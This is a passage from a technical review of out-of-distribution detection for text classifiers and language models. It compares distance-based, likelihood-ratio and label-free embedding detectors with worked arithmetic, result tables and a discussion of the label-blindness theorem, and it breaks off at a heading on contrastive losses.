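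*Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) compared wording with meaning more directly. For each of 8,327 short texts, a language model wrote a faithful rewrite in another style and a near-copy with one fact altered, such as "beryllium" in place of "magnesium". An embedding model with 80 million parameters placed the near-copy closer than the rewrite to the original in 99.6% of cases. Length explains part of this, since the rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, and the gap in closeness between the two versions grew with the rewrite's length. But the gap in the quarter of cases with the least expansion was still about half as large as in the quarter with the most. Even after Adeola trained the model to place the rewrite closer, it did so in only 29% of cases.

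The original model's embeddings did reflect content, however. The model ranked a restyled version of the same text above a text with entirely different content in 99.9% of cases. Both candidates differed from the original text in style, so style gave neither an advantage. Together, the two results suggest that embeddings capture overall content well, but that a change confined to a few words, such as a refund request inside an otherwise ordinary film review, has little effect on them.

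Embeddings also miss some aspects of style. Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026), in *STEB*, assembled 96 datasets in seven languages for tasks such as recognising an author, and found that embeddings designed for meaning consistently failed on stylistic tasks. The background features that dominate distances are therefore probably coarser ones, such as source, language, genre and length. A distance score might not change at all if one film critic replaced another. Conversely, one set of embeddings designed for style still contained a large amount of information about content, according to *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026).

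### The arithmetic of distance

The Mahalanobis score sums over all the directions of the embedding. If the axes follow the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, the squared distance from a class mean is

$$\mathrm{MD}(z)=\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{l_d^2}{v_d},$$

where $l_d$ is the text's displacement along direction $d$ and $v_d$ is the variance of the ID texts along it. Each direction contributes 1 on average for a familiar text, whether or not it has anything to do with the labels. An embedding of 768 numbers therefore gives familiar texts an average squared distance of about 768, and the contribution of a few meaningful directions can disappear in the random variation of the rest.

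Dividing by the variance can also magnify a change of domain. If all the training texts are film reviews, they vary little along a direction that separates film reviews from restaurant reviews. A restaurant review may then lie many standard deviations away along that direction. Nearest-neighbour distance skips this division, but it also sums squared differences over every direction.

Suppose an embedding has one direction for meaning and 100 for background. Familiar texts follow a normal distribution with variance 1 in each direction and no correlation between directions. Their squared distance from the centre then follows a chi-square distribution with $D=101$ degrees of freedom, which has mean $D$ and variance $2D$.

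For unfamiliar texts, let $\delta$ be the sum of the squared displacements of their centre, in standard deviations. Their squared distance follows a noncentral chi-square distribution, with mean $D+\delta$ and variance $2D+4\delta$. If we approximate both distributions by normal curves, the squared distance of a random unfamiliar text minus that of a random familiar one has mean $\delta$ and variance $4D+4\delta$. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive, so

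$$\mathrm{AUROC}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{2\sqrt{D+\delta}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(u)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable is below $u$.

A new meaning three standard deviations away gives $\delta=3^2=9$. A background change of one standard deviation in each of the 100 background directions gives $\delta=100$. The table also shows that dropping 95 of the background directions reduces the second $\delta$ to 5.

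| Directions kept | Shift | Mean squared distance, familiar → unfamiliar | Value inside Φ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 meaning, 100 background | new meaning | 101 → 110 | 9/(2√110) = 0.43 | 0.67 |
| 1 meaning, 100 background | new background | 101 → 201 | 100/(2√201) = 3.53 | above 0.99 |
| 1 meaning, 5 background | new meaning | 6 → 15 | 9/(2√15) = 1.16 | 0.88 |
| 1 meaning, 5 background | new background | 6 → 11 | 5/(2√11) = 0.75 | 0.77 |

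With all 101 directions, the score detects the modest but widespread background change almost perfectly and often misses the large change of meaning. With only six directions, it detects the change of meaning better than the background change. The normal approximation is less accurate for six directions than for 101, but it is still close to the exact AUROCs of 0.89 for the new meaning and 0.78 for the new background. With the meaning direction alone, the AUROC would be 0.97 for the new meaning and 0.5 for the new background.

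The example assumes that a background shift affects many directions and a semantic shift only one. A background change of three standard deviations in a single direction would be as hard to detect as the new meaning, with an AUROC of 0.67. Real background shifts can also be small, like the change from BBC articles to CNN and Daily Mail articles, which the Mahalanobis score mostly missed in Hofmann and colleagues' experiment.

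Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) simulated the same problem in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. Only one of 1,024 directions distinguished the unfamiliar examples, which lay eight standard deviations from the nearest known class. The AUROC was 0.831, and the approximation above gives 0.83. With real images, they found that unfamiliar classes differed clearly from known ones in the 120 directions of greatest variance. The remaining directions were similar for both groups but contributed much of the total distance.

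Dropping directions requires knowing which ones to drop. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) used the OOD images themselves to choose the most useful directions for several image classifiers. This raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so a developer could not have chosen them in advance.

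### Density and the likelihood ratio

A density score adds up tokens in the same way that a distance score adds up directions. In their 2019 paper on likelihood ratios, Ren and colleagues divide the log-probability of a sequence into a background part $B$ and a semantic part $S$:

$$\log p(x)=\sum_{t\in B}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})+\sum_{t\in S}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $x_t$. Suppose that a film review has 20 tokens, that only two of them carry the verdict, and that a language model gives every token a probability of 0.1, for a perplexity of 10. If a new meaning makes the two verdict tokens ten times less probable, the perplexity rises to 12.6. If a new domain makes the other 18 tokens merely half as probable, it rises to 18.7. Real tokens do not divide so neatly, since a word such as "gripping" can indicate both the verdict and the genre.

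This reasoning fits the finding in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* that perplexity usually beat classifier confidence on background shifts. However, repeated phrases can make even unfamiliar text look probable. The reasoning applies to the density of the input text, and the perplexity of a system's output can behave differently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) measured the perplexity of summaries from a system trained on BBC news. For CNN and Daily Mail articles, the AUROC was 0.424, slightly worse than guessing.

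Background can even reverse the ranking. In the 2019 paper, Ren and colleagues trained a density model on small pictures of clothing and tested it on handwritten digits. The digits scored as more familiar than the clothing, with an AUROC of 0.089. The score had a correlation of 0.85 with the number of empty pixels, and the digits had more of them. On bacterial DNA, the AUROC was 0.626, and the score depended heavily on the proportion of two of the four chemical letters.

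Their remedy compares two models:

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x)=\log\frac{p_{\theta}(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)}.$$

The main model $p_\theta$ learns from the ID data. The background model $p_{\theta_0}$ has the same architecture but learns from a damaged copy of the data, in which the researchers replace randomly chosen positions with other characters, usually 10% to 20% of them. The damage should destroy the meaningful patterns and leave the overall statistics mostly intact. If both models then give the background about the same probability, it cancels, leaving

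$$\mathrm{LLR}(x)\approx\sum_{t\in S}\log\frac{p_{\theta}(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{p_{\theta_0}(x_t\mid x_{<t})}.$$

In the film example, suppose the background model gives each verdict token a probability of 0.02, whatever the meaning. A familiar review scores 2 log(0.1/0.02) = 3.2, and a review with the new meaning scores 2 log(0.01/0.02) = −1.4. If a change of domain halves the probability of the other 18 tokens under both models, the familiar review still scores 3.2, so under these ideal conditions the ratio depends only on meaning.

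The ratio raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 on the pictures and from 0.626 to 0.755 on DNA. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) criticizes the method for adding two settings to tune and for working only if both models capture the background equally well. Ren and colleagues tuned these settings on a separate set of OOD examples. A developer may not have such examples, but Ren and colleagues also suggest simulating them.

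Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019) extended the likelihood ratio to text in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, using requests to dialogue systems. They trained the background model on sentences in which they replaced each word with probability 0.5, drawing the replacements uniformly, in proportion to word frequency, or in proportion to the square root of word frequency. Their language models were long short-term memory networks.

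The OOD text for SNIPS consisted of some types of request that were removed from the training data. For ROSTD, annotators wrote about 4,600 new requests that the system did not cover, such as "fix a pot of coffee".

| Score | SNIPS, AUROC | ROSTD, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.817 | 0.954 |
| Ratio, all words equally | 0.900 | 0.947 |
| Ratio, by frequency | 0.940 | 0.936 |
| Ratio, by square root of frequency | 0.927 | 0.964 |

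Gangal and colleagues write that the likelihood ratio always did better than likelihood alone, but two of its three versions lowered the AUROC on ROSTD, while all three helped on SNIPS. This pattern makes sense if the ratio mainly removes the influence of background. The SNIPS requests differ from the training data chiefly in what the user wants. The ROSTD requests come from different writers and include general statements and opinion questions, so their background may have helped the plain language model detect them. The SNIPS gains are uncertain, because the test set has only 700 sentences and results varied considerably depending on which types were removed.

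The assumption that the background cancels is also less secure in the text version. Replacing half of the words breaks up grammar and common phrases, which belong to the background as much as to the meaning. The two models may therefore give different scores to background tokens, where the method needs their scores to match.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

In 2021, Ren and colleagues applied the same idea to embeddings. They subtract a background distance from the distance to each class:

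$$\mathrm{RMD}_k(z)=\mathrm{MD}_k(z)-\mathrm{MD}_0(z),\qquad S_{\mathrm{RMD}}(x)=-\min_k \mathrm{RMD}_k(z).$$

$\mathrm{MD}_k$ is the usual squared distance to the mean of class $k$, and $\mathrm{MD}_0$ is the squared distance to the mean of a single Gaussian fitted to all the training embeddings, regardless of label. Each squared distance is, apart from constants, the negative log-density of a Gaussian, so the difference between the two is a log-likelihood ratio.

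The class Gaussians and the overall Gaussian have nearly the same mean and variance along directions that do not distinguish the known classes, so subtracting the overall distance from the class distance cancels the contributions of those directions. The overall Gaussian is much wider along directions that do distinguish the classes, so a text far from every class keeps a large relative distance. In the simulation with 1,024 directions, the subtraction raised the AUROC from 0.831 to 1.

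On text, the benefit of the relative distance depended on the embeddings. Ren and colleagues tested it on the dialogue requests of CLINC150. With pretrained BERT embeddings, it raised the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.920. After fine-tuning on the known types of request, the plain distance scored 0.979 and the relative one 0.976. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had already removed most of the irrelevant variation.

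The subtraction also removes evidence of a new class if that class differs from the known ones only along a direction that does not distinguish the known ones from each other. For example, a film classifier's two classes differ in praise and complaint, but a refund request may differ from both in some other way. If the training data have only one class, the two Gaussians are identical and every text gets a relative distance of zero.

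Summarisers and translation systems have no classes, so Ren and colleagues (2022) needed another background. For the summariser trained on BBC news, they fitted the second Gaussian to general web text. The score then measures how much more an article resembles BBC news than general web text. This made domain changes easier to detect, raising the AUROC from 0.651 to 0.828 for CNN and Daily Mail articles and from 0.799 to 0.930 for a collection from 38 publications. The same subtraction can therefore suppress or emphasise a change of domain, depending on the background data.

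For an English–French translation system, the relative distance improved detection of medical text from 0.704 to 0.840, but detection of one set of legal texts fell from 0.511 to 0.389. Ren and colleagues point out that the legal texts shared more individual words with the training data than any other test set did, and all their methods had trouble with these texts.

Both distances also depend on how well a Gaussian describes the data. *Rainproof* (2022) shows that the embeddings of a text generator's inputs can form several clumps. A single Gaussian fitted to them also covers the gaps between the clumps, so an unfamiliar text in a gap can look close to the centre.

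More recent tests of these distances on near-OOD data mainly use images. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) found that the plain Mahalanobis distance still performed poorly on images that closely resembled the training data, and that adjusting the covariance matrix improved both the plain and the relative version. Li and colleagues found that the relative distance helped little or not at all with vision transformers, a common type of image model, and sometimes made detection worse. They attribute this to estimating both Gaussians from ID data, which cannot show in advance which directions will distinguish the unfamiliar images.

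## The view that general-purpose embeddings are enough

If distance scores respond mainly to domain and style, then any pretrained language model provides a good detector of text from the wrong domain. Uppaal and colleagues make this case most fully. They consider high-risk uses such as finance and medicine, where a wrong prediction can cause serious harm and it is reasonable to pass anything unusual to an expert. A detector for this purpose needs only a collection of ordinary inputs and a model that places similar texts close together, with no information about the task.

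On this view, fine-tuning on labels makes unfamiliar text harder to detect. A film-review classifier learns to separate praise from complaint, and that training does nothing to preserve the difference between a film review and a recipe. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers*, also point out that summarisation and topic modelling have no labels, and that the requests users send to a deployed system keep changing and rarely come with them.

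### RoBERTa with and without fine-tuning

Uppaal and colleagues compared the pretrained base version of RoBERTa with three fine-tuned versions, each trained for ten epochs (passes through the labelled ID data):

- Cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, trains the model to give the right label a high probability.
- Task-adaptive pretraining (TAPT) continues the masked-word training on the ID texts for three epochs before the cross-entropy training.
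- Supervised contrastive learning (SupCon) combines cross-entropy with a loss that pulls embeddings with the same label together and pushes the others apart.

They scored each version by nearest-neighbour distance and by Mahalanobis distance. Since the Mahalanobis score uses class means, only the nearest-neighbour score is strictly label-free.

Seven of the nine dataset pairs use 20 Newsgroups, a set of posts from online discussion groups on 20 topics, as the ID data. The table gives FPR95, where lower is better. The fine-tuned columns show the best result from the three training methods for each pair.

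| ID → OOD | Nearest neighbour, pretrained | Nearest neighbour, fine-tuned | Mahalanobis, pretrained | Mahalanobis, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups → SST-2 | 0% | 15.5% | 0% | 8.7% |
| 20 Newsgroups → MNLI | 0% | 26.3% | 0% | 15.6% |
| 20 Newsgroups → RTE | 0% | 39.3% | 0% | 24.8% |
| 20 Newsgroups → IMDB | 1.9% | 22.7% | 1.2% | 15.0% |
| 20 Newsgroups → Multi30K (image captions) | 0% | 25.8% | 0% | 16.7% |
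| 20 Newsgroups → NewsCategory (HuffPost) | 0% | 33.9% | 0% | 21.9% |
| 20 Newsgroups → CLINC150 | 0% | 24.7% | 0% | 18.9% |
| IMDB → SST-2 | 21.0% | 74.1% | 0.4% | 61.8% |

The pretrained model did better on every pair. On RTE, for example, it missed none of the OOD texts, while the best fine-tuned version missed about a quarter. Most figures come from a single run, but three-run averages for two of the pairs gave the same results.

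Fine-tuning sometimes did less damage. Uppaal and colleagues included an earlier contrastive method by Zhou, Liu and Chen for comparison. It had an FPR95 of only 0.5% on both Multi30K and CLINC150 with Mahalanobis distance, but it accepted 85% of the Multi30K captions with nearest-neighbour distance.

Uppaal and colleagues class all seven 20 Newsgroups pairs as semantic shifts, but the datasets in each pair differ in much more than meaning. The film reviews in SST-2, for instance, differ from newsgroup posts in style, length and task. Arora and colleagues would call this a task shift and exclude it. The zeros in the table therefore show that pretrained embeddings can detect text that differs in many ways at once, but they are little evidence of how well the embeddings detect new meaning alone.

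The last pair, IMDB and SST-2, is more informative about background shift because both datasets contain film reviews with the same two labels and differ mainly in length and source. The pretrained model's large advantage on this pair is the study's best evidence that general-purpose embeddings detect background shift.

### Domain clusters and class clusters

Uppaal and colleagues attribute these results to the shape of the embedding space. Before fine-tuning, each dataset formed one tight domain cluster, much as Aharoni and Goldberg had found. The class centres of 20 Newsgroups were on average 1.5 degrees apart, while a typical post lay 4.3 degrees from its own class centre. The 20 topics therefore overlapped almost completely, and texts from another dataset fell outside the cluster.

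One epoch of fine-tuning moved the class centres to about 90 degrees apart, splitting the single domain cluster into many class clusters with empty space between them. An unfamiliar text fits none of the classes exactly, so its embedding tends to land between the clusters it most resembles. Many unfamiliar texts then lie close enough to a known class to pass as familiar.

The effect of *k* in the nearest-neighbour score supports this account. With fine-tuned models, detection stayed strong until *k* reached the number of training texts in a class, roughly 400 to 600. Beyond that point, even a familiar post's *k*-th neighbour belongs to another class, so the distance between them is about as large as it would be for an unfamiliar text. The pretrained model has no class clusters, and it still performed well at larger values of *k*.

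### When to stop fine-tuning

Without any training on labels, a model classifies no better than guessing. Linear probing addresses this by training only a classification layer and leaving the embeddings unchanged. On 20 Newsgroups, it reached 61% accuracy after 100 epochs, compared with 86% after ten epochs of full fine-tuning.

Uppaal and colleagues therefore recommend early stopping, which ends fine-tuning before detection deteriorates too far. The table shows their results for cross-entropy training. The three values in each cell are for the pretrained model, the model after one epoch and the model after ten.

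| ID → OOD | Classification accuracy | Nearest neighbour, AUROC | Mahalanobis, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups → RTE | 5%, 79%, 86% | 1.000, 0.934, 0.922 | 1.000, 0.961, 0.945 |
| IMDB → SST-2 | 50%, 94%, 94% | 0.967, 0.894, 0.865 | 0.996, 0.951, 0.893 |
| NewsCategory, known → new classes | 5%, 75%, 89% | 0.816, 0.927, 0.924 | 0.550, 0.829, 0.887 |

The advice to stop after one epoch works best for IMDB, where the last nine epochs added almost nothing to accuracy but raised the Mahalanobis FPR95 from 25% to 62%. On 20 Newsgroups, stopping after one epoch would lower accuracy by seven points for a small gain in detection. On NewsCategory, it would worsen both accuracy and the Mahalanobis score.

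### New categories from the same newspaper

Uppaal and colleagues tested same-domain novelty only on NewsCategory, a set of HuffPost articles. They split the articles into known and new categories, and kept near-duplicate categories such as "Arts" and "Arts & Culture" on the same side. The two groups therefore differed in topic, while source and style stayed roughly constant.

Here the pretrained model did worst. Its AUROC was 0.816 with nearest-neighbour distance and 0.550 with Mahalanobis distance, compared with 0.925 and 0.877 after fine-tuning. At the usual threshold, the pretrained model accepted 85% of the new-category articles with the first score and 94% with the second. Fine-tuning reduced both figures to about 47%, which still leaves nearly half of the new articles undetected. (The main results print identical rows for SupCon and cross-entropy on this pair, so they cannot show which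 is better.)

The domain-cluster account predicts this failure, because if all HuffPost articles form one cluster, articles from the new categories fall inside it. Before fine-tuning, the average new article was only 0.1 degrees farther from its nearest known class centre than the average familiar one. After one epoch of cross-entropy training, the difference was 12 degrees. Uppaal and colleagues therefore limit their claim of near-perfect detection to changes of domain.

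### Detection without labels

Xu and colleagues had already tried distance scores on pretrained embeddings in 2021, without using any labels. Their method draws on all 12 layers of the model, because an unfamiliar text may stand out by its vocabulary, its syntax or its meaning, and different layers capture these to different degrees. No single layer was best everywhere. With BERT's averaged token vectors, the top layer did best on film reviews and the bottom layer on dialogue requests. Their score is a weighted sum,

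$$A(x)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{12} w_\ell\,M_\ell(x),$$

where $M_\ell(x)$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance, in layer $\ell$, between the text and the mean of all ID texts. A higher value means a less familiar text. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the ID data, sets the weights $w_\ell$ from ID texts alone.

With pretrained RoBERTa, the score's AUROC was 0.998 when the ID data were SST film reviews and the OOD texts came from four other datasets. It was 0.786 on CLINC150, where the ID and OOD texts are both requests to the same kind of dialogue system. One out-of-scope CLINC150 request asks how to solve simple algebraic equations. The best single layer of BERT accepted it, apparently because many training requests also begin with "can you tell me how to", but the combined score flagged it. Both accepted another out-of-scope request, "what oil is best for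 chicken", which resembles the in-scope requests for recipes.

Fine-tuning helped in this study because it used no labels. Xu and colleagues continued RoBERTa's masked-word training on ID texts and also trained it to tell them from sentences in Wikipedia and a collection of books. Together, the two steps raised its AUROC to 0.999 on the film reviews and 0.844 on CLINC150. TAPT also begins with masked-word training on ID texts, so the damage Uppaal and colleagues observed probably comes from the later training on labels.

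Even researchers who favour fine-tuning have found advantages in scoring without labels. Podolskiy and colleagues report that Mahalanobis distance to a single overall mean was less affected by a reduction in training data. Results for text generators vary by task. The label-free method of Hofmann and colleagues reduced FPR95 from 27.8% to 4.7% for a summariser, but only from 77.1% to 70.4% for an English–French translation system.

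### The view in 2025 and 2026

In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to the safety of chat assistants. They cite the 2023 study for what they call the "fine-tuning paradox", in which fine-tuning a model for a task, though necessary for that task, damages the embedding structure that detection needs. Their detector uses three ready-made embedding models and about 40,000 harmless prompts. It flags any prompt whose embeddings have unusual neighbourhoods and needs no examples of harm.

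When set to catch 95% of the posts in OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, the detector wrongly flagged only 2.0% of harmless prompts. On XSTest, whose prompts are short, ordinary-looking questions, the same version wrongly flagged 88% and had an AUROC of 0.58, while another version reached 0.68. Tweets differ from instructions to an assistant whether or not they are offensive, so much of the success on OffensEval may come from this difference in genre.

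A fairer test took both the harmless and the toxic prompts from one benchmark, OR-Bench. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.93 and flagged 25% of the harmless prompts when set to catch 95% of the toxic ones. This suggests that the embeddings capture more than genre. However, two of the method's four neighbourhood measures depend on the other prompts in the test batch. Without them, the detector wrongly flagged roughly 20% to 35% of harmless prompts on the toxicity benchmarks, compared with 1% to 2% for the full method.

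In *Text-ADBench*, Xiao and Fan (2025) compared 33 kinds of embedding, most of them from large language models, and averaged the results over ten label-free detectors. They found that the choice of embedding mattered a lot and that elaborate detectors did no better than simple ones. *TAD-Bench* (2025) also found nearest-neighbour methods among the most robust. The best embeddings had average AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.98 when the reference texts were Wikipedia entries of one class and the unfamiliar ones came from four others. With positive IMDB reviews as the reference texts and negative ones as the unfamiliar texts, the averages ranged from 0.44 to 0.56, close to guessing.

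The IMDB result points to a basic limit of label-free detection. Reviews differ in plot, genre, length and verdict, and a detector given only positive reviews has no information that the verdict matters most. Topic shifts can also be hard to detect. With psychology abstracts as the reference and abstracts from other sciences as the unfamiliar texts, the best embedding averaged only 0.67.

In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) expect larger pretrained models to close much of the remaining gap. With label-free Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC on CLINC150 rose from 0.791 for BERT to 0.903 for Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model with four billion parameters. A very different detector, based on a small diffusion model, reached 0.900 with the same embeddings. It added about 5 milliseconds per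 request, so a system could reject a prompt before generating an answer.

They write that such detectors rival or outperform methods that use fine-tuning and class labels. For text, however, the only fine-tuned models they compare against are BERT models that Xu and colleagues fine-tuned without class labels, and the best of these scored 0.821 on CLINC150. In 2021, Ren and colleagues reached 0.979 on that dataset with a much smaller BERT model fine-tuned on the labelled requests.

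## The view that a detector must learn from labels, and how it is trained

Researchers who favour labels would expect the small fine-tuned BERT model to beat the larger label-free one on CLINC150, because they think labels determine which differences between texts count as differences of meaning.

If a training set contains only reviews of comedies and dramas, a horror review belongs to a new class for a genre classifier but is an ordinary input for a sentiment classifier. A detector trained on the texts without their labels gives the review the same score in both cases, so at any given threshold it is wrong in one of them.

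This argument shows that no label-free detector can suit every task, but one could still work on a particular task. People often choose labels, such as topics, that strongly affect the wording. A theorem published in 2025 states conditions under which a label-free detector is certain to fail.

### The label-blindness theorem

*Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2025) uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy $H(z)$ is the average number of bits needed to record $z$. The mutual information $I(a;b)$ is the number of bits that knowing $b$ saves in recording $a$, and it is zero when $a$ and $b$ are independent.

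The theorem assumes that an input $x$ consists of two independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$. A network learns a representation $z$ of the input by practising a surrogate task, which is a training exercise that needs no human labels. The right answer to this exercise, $y_1$, depends only on $x_1$. The representation must be sufficient, meaning that it keeps everything in the input that helps to predict $y_1$. Among the sufficient representations, training picks one that minimises the information-bottleneck loss,

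$$\mathcal{L}=I(x;z)-\beta\,I(z;y_1),$$

which rewards information about the task and penalises everything else that the representation stores. The theorem concludes that $I(x_2;z)=0$, so the representation contains nothing about $x_2$.

The proof amounts to counting bits. Since $z$ is computed from $x$, the first term of the loss equals $H(z)$. The second term is the same for every sufficient representation, so only $H(z)$ is left to minimise. A sufficient representation determines $y_1$ completely, and therefore

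$$H(z)=H(y_1)+H(z\mid y_1).$$

The minimum has $H(z\mid y_1)=0$, which means that $z$ records the answer to the surrogate task and nothing more. That answer depends only on $x_1$. (Yang and colleagues take a longer route, comparing representations that draw on $x_1$, on $x_2$ and on both.)

For example, suppose that reviews are split evenly between comedies and horror films and between positive and negative verdicts, and that genre and verdict are independent. The surrogate task is to predict the genre. A representation that stores only the genre uses 1 bit and has a loss of $1-\beta$. One that also stores the verdict uses 2 bits and predicts the genre no better, so its loss is $2-\beta$, and training therefore discards the verdict.

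A lemma shows that training only on positive reviews does not avoid this problem. Because genre and verdict are independent, the positive reviews contain the same mixture of genres as the whole collection, and the verdict is no more useful for the surrogate task than before. Any score computed from the representation then has the same distribution for positive and negative reviews, so its AUROC is 0.5.

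The training texts contained evidence that a negative review would be unfamiliar, since none of them was negative. A perfect density model of the full text would give a negative review a probability of zero. The detector fails because compression removes this evidence before it computes its score.

Real features are seldom fully independent, so Yang and colleagues extend the result with Fano's inequality, a standard bound on the error of any guess. If $P(e)$ is the probability of guessing $y$ wrongly from $z$, and $H_b(e)$ is the entropy of that event, then

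$$H_b(e)+P(e)\log(|\mathcal{Y}|-1)\ \geq\ H(y)-I(z;y),$$

where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible values of $y$. Let $y$ record only whether a text is ID or OOD, with both equally common. The second term on the left is then zero, and the bound becomes $H_b(e)\geq 1-I(z;y)$. With no information the error rate is 50%. With a tenth of a bit it is at least 32%, and with half a bit at least 11%. Yang and colleagues call the case of very little information approximate label blindness. The inequality sets no point at which a detector counts as blind, and it limits only how good a detector can be. An actual distance score may do much worse than the information in its embedding would allow.

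The proof also applies when the training task is to predict human labels. If a network learns only to separate positive from negative reviews, and compresses as the theorem assumes, it discards everything independent of that label. If refund requests were equally common in positive and negative reviews, the network would not be able to detect them. So the theorem gives a reason to doubt representations learned without labels, but it does not guarantee that training on the known labels preserves the features that mark an unknown class.

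### The Adjacent OOD test

The theorem suggests that a detector blind to a set of labels should fail whichever of those labels the evaluator treats as familiar. To test this, Yang and colleagues hold out a random quarter of a dataset's classes as OOD, keep the rest as ID, and repeat this with three different splits. They call it Adjacent OOD detection because the familiar and unfamiliar items can share almost everything except the label. For example, a set of photographs might include the same face with a familiar and an unfamiliar expression.

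All their experiments use images. The datasets cover seven facial expressions, 196 models of car and 101 kinds of food. The table gives AUROC.

| Detector | Training | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | class labels | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.788 |
| Nearest neighbour | matching altered copies of a picture | 0.520 | 0.525 | 0.611 |
| Mahalanobis | matching altered copies of a picture | 0.550 | 0.527 | 0.644 |
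| Nearest neighbour | recognising how far a picture is rotated | 0.461 | 0.511 | 0.497 |
| Reconstruction error | redrawing masked parts of a picture | 0.547 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| CLIPN, one of three scores | pictures with captions | 0.442 | 0.811 | 0.849 |

The detectors trained without labels or captions were close to guessing on faces and cars. On far-OOD images, the nearest-neighbour detector from the second row had AUROCs between 0.981 and 0.998, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the problem. Labels helped, but not enough to make a reliable detector, since MSP still accepted between 81% and 89% of the unfamiliar images at the usual threshold.

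Blindness also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR10, whose ten classes include aeroplanes and dogs, the same label-free nearest-neighbour method reached 0.776, against 0.853 for MSP. Yang and colleagues attribute the label-free method's score to the classes looking quite different from each other, so features learned for another purpose also help tell them apart.

CLIPN's results follow a similar pattern. It detected new cars and new foods better than the classifier trained on labels, and its pretraining captions often name the make and model of a car or the kind of food. It did poorly on facial expressions, and captions containing the word "angry" often belonged to pictures without a human face, such as one of a fist. Captions are a kind of label, but Yang and colleagues say their theory does not extend to pretraining on them.

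They accept label-free detection in some cases. A system that only has to recognise that a patient has some disease can treat a new disease as familiar without doing harm. New classes are also unlikely when a collection can be complete, as with Second World War aircraft. Most collections can't be complete. A collection of today's diseases, for example, cannot include a disease that first appears next year.

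### From the theorem to language models

Language models violate the theorem's assumptions. They are trained to predict words, which depend on topic, the writer's verdict and nearly everything else that people label. For example, detecting the writer's displeasure helps a model fill the gap in "the plot was ___ and I left early". The label is therefore not independent of the surrogate task, and strict label blindness does not apply.

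The assumption of compression is also doubtful. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that transformer language models map different input texts to different sequences of internal vectors, at the start of training and afterwards. They found no collisions in billions of tests on six models, and their algorithm reconstructs the exact input from the vectors. Yang and colleagues themselves allow an exception for cases where compression is impossible. Pooling the token vectors into one embedding can still lose information, but that loss comes from the pooling, not from the bottleneck in the theorem.

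The experiments of Uppaal and colleagues also suggest that pretrained embeddings can be used to detect some semantic shifts without fine-tuning. Their closest match to the Adjacent OOD test was detecting new HuffPost categories. On that task, nearest-neighbour distance did worse with pretrained RoBERTa than after fine-tuning, but still far better than guessing.

A weaker form of the argument still holds, because a distance score can miss information that an embedding contains. On Saghir's tweets, the distance score did worse than guessing, but a linear classifier trained on labels did better than guessing with the same features. For language models, the main use of labels is probably to give the relevant directions more weight in the score. The training methods below do this in different ways.

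### Fine-tuning with Mahalanobis distance

The simplest method is to fine-tune the model as a classifier and measure Mahalanobis distance in the new embedding space. The classification layer has one weight vector per label, and a label's score is the dot product of its vector with the text's embedding. Cross-entropy training raises the score for the right label and lowers the others. This moves each text's embedding towards the weight vector of its own label and away from the rest, so texts with the same label cluster together.

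Podolskiy and colleagues examined RoBERTa after training on the 150 request types of CLINC150. The class centres were almost at right angles to each other, as Uppaal and colleagues later found for newsgroup topics, and at nearly the same distance from the origin. The average cosine similarity between a request and its own centre was 0.96. In a convolutional network trained on the same labels, the centres were less distinct, with an average similarity to each other of 0.35, compared with 0 in RoBERTa.

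This arrangement leaves room for unseen classes. If we scale all the vectors to length 1, a familiar request with a similarity of 0.96 to its centre is about 0.28 away from it. A request that shares features with two known types might land midway between their centres, 0.71 from each. For example, a question about insurance for a rental car could share features with both car rental requests and insurance questions.

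A new request can also fall outside the region of the known classes. The 150 class centres span at most 150 directions, far fewer than the embedding has. Familiar requests vary little along the remaining directions, so Mahalanobis distance magnifies any deviation along them. Podolskiy and colleagues found that unfamiliar requests had large values beyond the 150th direction, but not in RoBERTa before fine-tuning or in the convolutional network.

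On CLINC150, fine-tuned RoBERTa had an AUROC of 0.984 and an FPR95 of 7.3% with Mahalanobis distance, compared with 0.971 and 12.5% with MSP. On SNIPS, where the unfamiliar requests are held-out types from the same dataset, the AUROC with Mahalanobis distance was 0.976. FPR95 averaged 11.2%, but its standard deviation was 10.5 points because the result depended heavily on which types were missing from training.

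Training on labels teaches a model to notice a difference only if that difference separates two known labels. CLINC150 has a request type for sending a text message, and the detector wrongly accepted "read my friend's text message" as familiar. Nothing in the training labels had required the model to distinguish reading from sending. In SNIPS, a search for film screenings was hard to separate from a search for creative works when only one of the two was a known type.

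### Two contrastive losses

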